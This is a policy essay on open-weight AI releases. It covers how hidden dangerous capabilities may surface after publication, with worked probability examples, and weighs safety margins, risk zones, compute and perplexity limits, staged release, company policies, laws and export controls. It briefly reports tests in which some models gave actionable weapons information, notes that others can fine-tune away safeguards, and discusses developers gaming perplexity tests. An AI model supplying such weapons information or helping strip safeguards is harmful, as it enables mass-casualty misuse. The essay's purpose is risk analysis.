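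Few attacks have been recorded, even though a test by Hadley's organisation suggests that models can give attackers useful information. The organisation put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Fifteen gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the testers could find online. Nine gave accurate information that somebody could act on. The test measured what the models would provide, and nobody tried to carry out an attack with the answers.

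The evidence is already clear for some harms. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors found that fake sexual images made with open models had harmed people by 2024. The uncertainty is greatest for rare attacks, any one of which could kill many people.

### What two quiet years prove

Suppose a developer publishes a strong model and two years pass without serious harm. How much this shows about the safety of the release depends on how likely a hidden danger was to appear in that time.

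Suppose that developers publish 100 models that look equally harmless, but 20 of them have a dangerous latent capability. Each of those 20 has a 10 percent chance per year of revealing it. About 18 of them will still look harmless after one year, and about 16 after two. The 80 safe models will also look harmless, so after two years the chance that a harmless-looking model is dangerous will have fallen only from 20 percent to about 17 percent (16.2 ÷ 96.2).

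If the yearly chance is 70 percent instead, six of the dangerous models are still quiet after one year and about two after the second. The chance that a quiet model is dangerous falls to 1.8 ÷ 81.8, or about 2 percent. In general, if *p* is the original estimate, *q* the yearly chance of discovery and *n* the number of quiet years:

new estimate = *p*(1 − *q*)^*n* ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*)^*n* + 1 − *p*]

The table shows the result for an original estimate of 20 percent.

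| Yearly chance that a hidden danger surfaces | After 1 quiet year | After 2 quiet years | After 5 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 17% | 13% |
| 30% | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| 70% | 7% | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

At a yearly chance of 10 percent, it would take about 15 years without harm to bring the estimate below 5 percent, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

The formula also assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. Measurements of old models suggest that C rises in steps, so a danger may be almost impossible to find until somebody invents the right method. Suppose the yearly chance is 2 percent for the first two years and 50 percent in the third, when a new training method becomes available. After two years without harm, the estimate is still 19 percent, but the chance that the danger surfaces in the coming year has risen from 0.4 percent at release to almost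 10 percent.

Secrecy weakens the evidence further. Suppose the yearly chance of a discovery is 70 percent, but only one discovery in seven becomes public. The yearly chance of a public discovery is then 10 percent, so two quiet years again lower the estimate only to 17 percent. By then, some criminal group or government may already be using the ability.

### The case for learning from use

Supporters of open release can answer that hidden abilities will not stay hidden for long when thousands of people work with a model. If 1,000 groups each have an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of finding a dangerous ability, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 63 percent. Two quiet years would then be strong evidence of safety, much stronger than two quiet years for a closed model that only a few teams examine.

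However, many users try similar methods, so their chances are not independent. If all 1,000 groups lack the same training technique, they may all fail because of it. Most of them are also trying to build useful products and would not notice if their model could help make a weapon. Once a better model appears, many will stop working on the old one, so it may remain harmless only because people have lost interest.

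If years pass after a release without public warnings of danger, that should be stronger evidence of safety in hacking than in biology. Anyone with a computer can test whether an attack program works, and security researchers have good reasons to publish what they find. But few people can check a model's advice about a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and those who can should not publish the details.

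Supporters can also argue that early releases of weak models help society prepare for stronger ones. If a weak model causes only minor harm, people can learn which defences fail, how quickly others improve published weights, and how far altered copies spread. NTIA's main reason for not restricting releases was similar.

Society adapts best when small harms come before large ones. Fraud and minor hacking may provide many early warnings, but a model that cannot help with a biological weapon may cause no biological harm at all until a new method makes it or its successor capable enough to help. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* raises the possibility that the dangers of open models will become clear only after a major misuse, which could also turn the public against openness.

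The harmless record of weak models is also poor evidence about strong ones. Ten small models that stay harmless for five years may show that such models are safe to publish, but a model trained with a hundred times as much computation may have abilities that none of them had. Researchers can learn more by trying each new method on old weights and publishing the general result, including failures. If the estimated chance that the weights hold a hidden danger is 20 percent, and a team would have a 70 percent chance each year of finding any such danger, two years of failed attempts would lower the estimate to about 2 percent. Ordinary use might not lower it that far in decades.

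## How release decisions could take later improvement into account

Retesting old models shows how fast published weights improve, and developers could use this evidence to decide whether to publish a new model. Several proposed rules for doing so differ in what the developer measures, how much later improvement it allows for and how long it waits before publishing.

### Leaving a safety margin

The simplest rule is to publish only models that score well below the danger level. Davidson and colleagues call this gap a safety buffer. They treat any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and advise developers to test with the best methods available and to take precautions, such as restricting access, before a model reaches the danger level.

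A developer can build a buffer into how it scores a test. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10 percent of the time and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. At a 10 percent success rate, someone who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The buffer accounts well for such persistent users, but not for tasks that the model always fails today and might succeed at after better training.

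A developer that publishes a model's weights needs a larger safety margin than one that can watch how people use the model and step in, as Anthropic can with the models it hosts. To set the margin, the developer has to estimate how fast better methods will improve the published model and decide how many years to cover. In the worked example, the danger level is a score of 60 and better methods add 8 points a year. A five-year margin is therefore 5 × 8 = 40 points, so the developer may publish only models that score under 20. The table compares this with a case in which the yearly gain starts at 8 points and halves each year.

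| Years the margin covers | Highest safe score if methods add 8 points every year | Highest safe score if the gain halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 36 | 46 |
| 5 | 20 | 44.5 |
| 10 | None | 44 |

Published weights remain available indefinitely. If methods keep adding 8 points a year, they will use up a 40-point margin in five years, an 80-point margin in ten, and any larger margin eventually. A margin can be permanent only if the total gain has a limit, as in the right-hand column, where it never exceeds 16 points. Davidson and colleagues expect some methods to give only a one-time gain, such as having a model answer many times and taking the most common answer. They see more room for improvement in tool use, scaffolds and artificially generated training data.

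A margin might last long enough in practice if improvement slows down, even if the total improvement has no upper limit. If methods added 8 points in the first year, half of 8 in the second, a third of 8 in the third and so on, the total would grow without limit, but a 40-point margin would still last more than 80 years.

The margin can also be smaller if other models will soon be just as dangerous. In the worked example, the best alternative reaches the danger level after three years, so the margin could cover only those three years, and a developer could publish any model that scores under 36. This works for a single developer, but alternatives become available only if somebody publishes them. If every developer kept to the same margin, the alternatives would improve more slowly and the margin would have to cover more years.

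Davidson and colleagues observe that large models often gain more from new methods than small ones do. For instance, step-by-step prompting helps large models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. If developers base their margin for later improvement on past gains in small models, it may therefore be too narrow for a large one.

In the example, a wide margin would limit the developer to models scoring under 20. The best alternative already scores 30 on release day, so the developer could publish only models worse than what people already have. Supporters of open release could fairly call this a ban in practice. They could add that the size of the margin depends on a forecast that nobody can check for years, whereas the signatories of the open letter want rules that respond to demonstrated harm. But publishing without a margin also relies on a forecast, namely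 that nobody will improve the model enough to matter.

### A lower limit for open models than for hosted ones

A hosted model needs only enough margin to last until the next test. If its developer tests it every six months and methods add 8 points a year to its score, a margin of 4 points is enough, and the developer can keep offering it until it scores 56. An open model that scored 56 would become dangerous in six months, and its developer could not withdraw it.

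Tse and colleagues, in their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, also recommend lower limits for open models, because more people can modify published weights and many will run them without oversight. They would judge a hosted model by what it can do with its safeguards in place, and an open one by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning.

They do not put a number on the difference, but they ask developers to weigh a model's capability together with where people will use it, who might misuse it and how much harm society can absorb. The same model could then be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. A company can choose which countries to offer a hosted service in, but it cannot keep published weights out of the least prepared places, so it should probably publish only models that would be acceptable there.

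The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after other people remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights, with documentation.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra precautions. The developer restricts access or opens it in stages.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line that marks an unacceptable outcome. The developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

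For a hosted model in the yellow zone, the developer can rely on filters, identity checks and monitoring. These do not work on downloaded copies, so for an open-weight model, the yellow zone mostly means the developer should not yet give the weights to everyone.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to retest a model after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A developer that added long reasoning to a model, for example, could not then rely on the old test results. But the list seems to describe changes the developer makes, and outsiders will make many of the later improvements to a published model. To catch those, a developer would also have to retest when someone else publishes a method that works on similar models, or when a much better teacher model appears.

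If a retest moves a published model into the red zone, the developer cannot recall it. According to Tse and colleagues, everyone else who handles the model then has to respond. They suggest that hosting sites could check who is downloading models, and that companies could share warnings. Developers could also study how people abuse similar hosted models, to guess what others are doing with downloaded copies. Identifying signals in the weights can link some versions to the original, though people can remove these signals with some effort.

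Retesting a published model can give defenders time to prepare, and a bad result would be a strong reason not to publish a similar one. But someone has to pay for the tests, and the model may no longer earn its developer any money.

The framework's limits could weaken over time because Tse and colleagues recommend lighter evaluation for models well below the best closed ones. As closed models improve, a level of ability that required thorough testing one year could qualify for a simplified check the next, even if it is no less dangerous. In Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel similarly criticized OpenAI's decision to compare gpt-oss with existing models, which they called a "moving target".

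Supporters of open release can object that a lower limit for open models gives hosted models too much credit. Tse and colleagues concede that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services some companies offer. They also suggest that limits for open models might rise if outsiders prove good at finding threats. The gap between the two limits should therefore depend on how much control the host actually has, so a company that barely monitors its customers has a weak case for a higher limit.

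### Judging a model's potential by compute or perplexity

A model's test scores can be badly misleading just before a new kind of training becomes available. For this reason, a LessWrong commenter urged developers to judge a release by the computing power used in training, or by the model's perplexity, rather than by its current abilities.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model has assigned some probability to the token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for a passage of *n* tokens, then:

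perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

Compute and perplexity mostly reflect pre-training, which is expensive to repeat, and depend much less on how well testers can bring out a model's abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* gives some support to using such measures, since pre-training compute predicted performance after post-training better than a model's earlier scores did.

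A compute limit can include a margin for later improvement. Suppose a government worries about any model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, and expects later methods to improve models as much as a 20-fold increase in compute would. It would set the limit at 10²⁶ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Many of the individual methods surveyed by Davidson and colleagues exceeded a 20-fold gain on some tests. The European Union's AI Act already has a compute threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties but does not forbid publication.

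Compute is a crude measure, however. A model trained on carefully filtered text counts the same as one trained on unfiltered text with the same compute. A small model can also gain a lot from training on a stronger model's outputs, which takes little compute. And developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If efficiency doubled every year, matching a model at the limit would take only an eighth as much compute after three years, so the government would have to keep lowering the limit. Davidson and colleagues add that monitoring large collections of chips would miss improvements made after training that take little compute, so they want separate rules for those.

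Perplexity avoids the efficiency problem because it measures what the training achieved rather than what went into it. It can also be measured on one kind of text, such as medical papers, which would help distinguish a filtered model from an unfiltered one.

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed limits on how far AI models may exceed human ability. AI companies would agree on the limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity to measure this. The limits would apply to the most advanced models whether or not anyone published the weights.

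Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The first objection matters less for release decisions than for limits on development. Other people will change a published model's post-training, so a measure that excludes it can be useful. But perplexity also leaves out the post-training that the developer has already done. A limit on the base model's perplexity would treat DeepSeek's V3 and R1 alike because they share their base weights, although R1 is far better at mathematics. That is right as long as outsiders, and not only DeepSeek, could turn V3 into R1.

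Gaming would also take a different form, because a developer that wants permission to publish has a reason to make its model look worse at predicting text. It might choose text that the model predicts badly, or submit a version that post-training has made worse at ordinary prediction. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the text in secret and testing the base model too. Kaplan's third objection applies here, since a developer close to the limit could use reinforcement learning to add ability without lowering the model's perplexity. Developers would therefore still need to test present abilities, and withhold a model that exceeds either limit.

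Supporters of open release also object that both measures could block a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The measures would also most restrict the largest models, which are often the most useful. The rule makes most sense for a large model with little post-training, because its current scores are a poor guide to how capable other people could make it. The rule is much harder to justify for a model that strong teams have already tried and failed to improve.

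### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also delay the decision to publish the weights, giving people some access to the model in the meantime and testing it again as new methods appear. In September 2024, Nesov warned that evaluators lacked o1-style training methods. Waiting about six months would have let them use the cheap methods that followed.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people would use it for harm. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

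Z.AI issued its release statement on 14 August 2026, and by mid-October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. The weights therefore came out at most about two months after the statement. That may be enough time to find faults and warn defenders. But if methods add 8 points a year, a developer who waits two months will see little more than one point of improvement. The stages also did not make the model harmless, since it could still build working attacks on Firefox.

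In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose a more lasting system. Developers would still publish most models. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to sensitive data. Other people could work with it in a sandbox, a closed environment for experimenting without obtaining the weights.

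A sandbox preserves the developer's choice better than restricted downloads do, because a single leaked copy can make a model public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Both require ongoing money, staff and computers. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that some models may become too capable for any safe form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

However long a developer delays publication, new methods can still appear afterward. Suppose that important methods appear at random, one every two years on average. The next one then has a 22 percent chance of appearing during a six-month delay and a 63 percent chance of appearing during a two-year delay. After either delay, the next method is still two years away on average, and the developer has learned only about the methods that appeared while it waited.

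A delay may still help a great deal by giving defenders time to prepare, so it is better to end a stage when particular defences are ready than on a fixed date. For a model that can hack software, the stage might last until software companies have used the model to find and repair flaws in their own products. Preparing biological defences would take much longer.

Supporters of open release object that users lose out with every month of delay, and that some of the losses are permanent. Access for vetted researchers also favours people at well-known institutions over small companies and independent programmers. A company might call a stage temporary and then extend it for years because the hosted model is profitable. It could answer part of this objection by announcing in advance what would have to happen before it published the weights.

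Releasing a model in stages also achieves little if a competitor publishes the weights of a similar one straight away. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests did not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check.

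### What companies have promised

Most companies give little attention to later improvement in their written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. One criterion is how a company accounts for post-training improvements when it assesses a model's abilities. On this criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 50 percent, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind scored 25 percent, Nvidia scored 10 percent, and the other six scored zero.

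Anthropic earned its score for taking account of widely accessible methods. Microsoft promised to reassess its models at least every six months, partly to track progress in fine-tuning and tools. These commitments suit hosted models, which a company can restrict if a retest reveals a new danger. Retesting a model whose weights have been published could reveal a new danger but would not remove it.

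Google DeepMind's policy lists "capability improvements after the risk assessment" among the factors the company could consider when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. But the company does not promise to consider them, and Stelling and colleagues found no numerical safety margin.

OpenAI scored 90 percent on a separate criterion, which measures whether a company tries as hard as an attacker would to bring out a model's abilities. The gap between this score and its 25 percent suggests that OpenAI's policy covers what a model can do now, C(0) in the worked example, much better than what people may get out of it later.

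Companies also say little about how the danger may change over time. Ten of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for monitoring risk factors outside their own models, such as attackers' skills and the falling cost of getting better performance from a model. Meta got some credit for noting that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. The grading also involved judgement. The review left out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, which make many of the strongest open-weight models. Amazon was among the companies that scored zero on later improvement, and it has since published Ergo.

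### What laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with later improvement more directly. It covers models that pose systemic risks, whether open-weight or closed. Signatories must test these models with state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could do. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for possible improvements after the assessment. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so a company could comply with a small one if it can defend its forecast.

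According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code emphasizes pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release. Tse and colleagues explain that anyone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its abilities or risks takes on a developer's legal duties. A company that adapts a model for its customers may well comply with these duties, but an anonymous person who removes the model's safeguards and uploads the result will not.

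California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a five-year margin therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a vague policy. Unless the law also sets a minimum, it may discourage the specific promises that would be most useful.

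American rules could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. Such a challenge is strongest against a rule that lets officials block publication because of what a model might do years later.

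Another objection is that strict rules in one country would only help its competitors. Hedlin (*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and argues that the United States must either make safer ones or leave the field to China. MacCarthy (*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 2026) would instead require every model, foreign or domestic, to undergo the same safety testing. A common test would remove much of the advantage of releasing a model first, but a government can enforce it only on companies that operate in its territory, so people there could still download a foreign model that had never passed.

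China might accept some limits of its own. Tech Policy Press points out that Xi Jinping followed his July 2026 call for openness with a call for "security and controllability".

### What export controls can do after publication

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order led Anthropic to disable both models. If the weights had been public, no order to Anthropic could have made the models unavailable.

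*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". The weights are no longer one of them. A government can still restrict the chips and rented computers that people need to fine-tune or run the largest models. It can also restrict access to stronger closed models, which people could otherwise use to train old weights or write scaffolds for them. These restrictions would slow the rise of C but would not remove any copies.

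These controls would have little effect on a small model that runs on one machine, or on someone who needs only a few answers about a weapon. They would also fail if another country supplied the chips or published a better teacher model. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Slowing misuse is a more modest aim, and a year's delay could still be valuable if defenders used it. But supporters of open release can reply that each order like the one in June gives foreign users another reason to download weights that no government can switch off.
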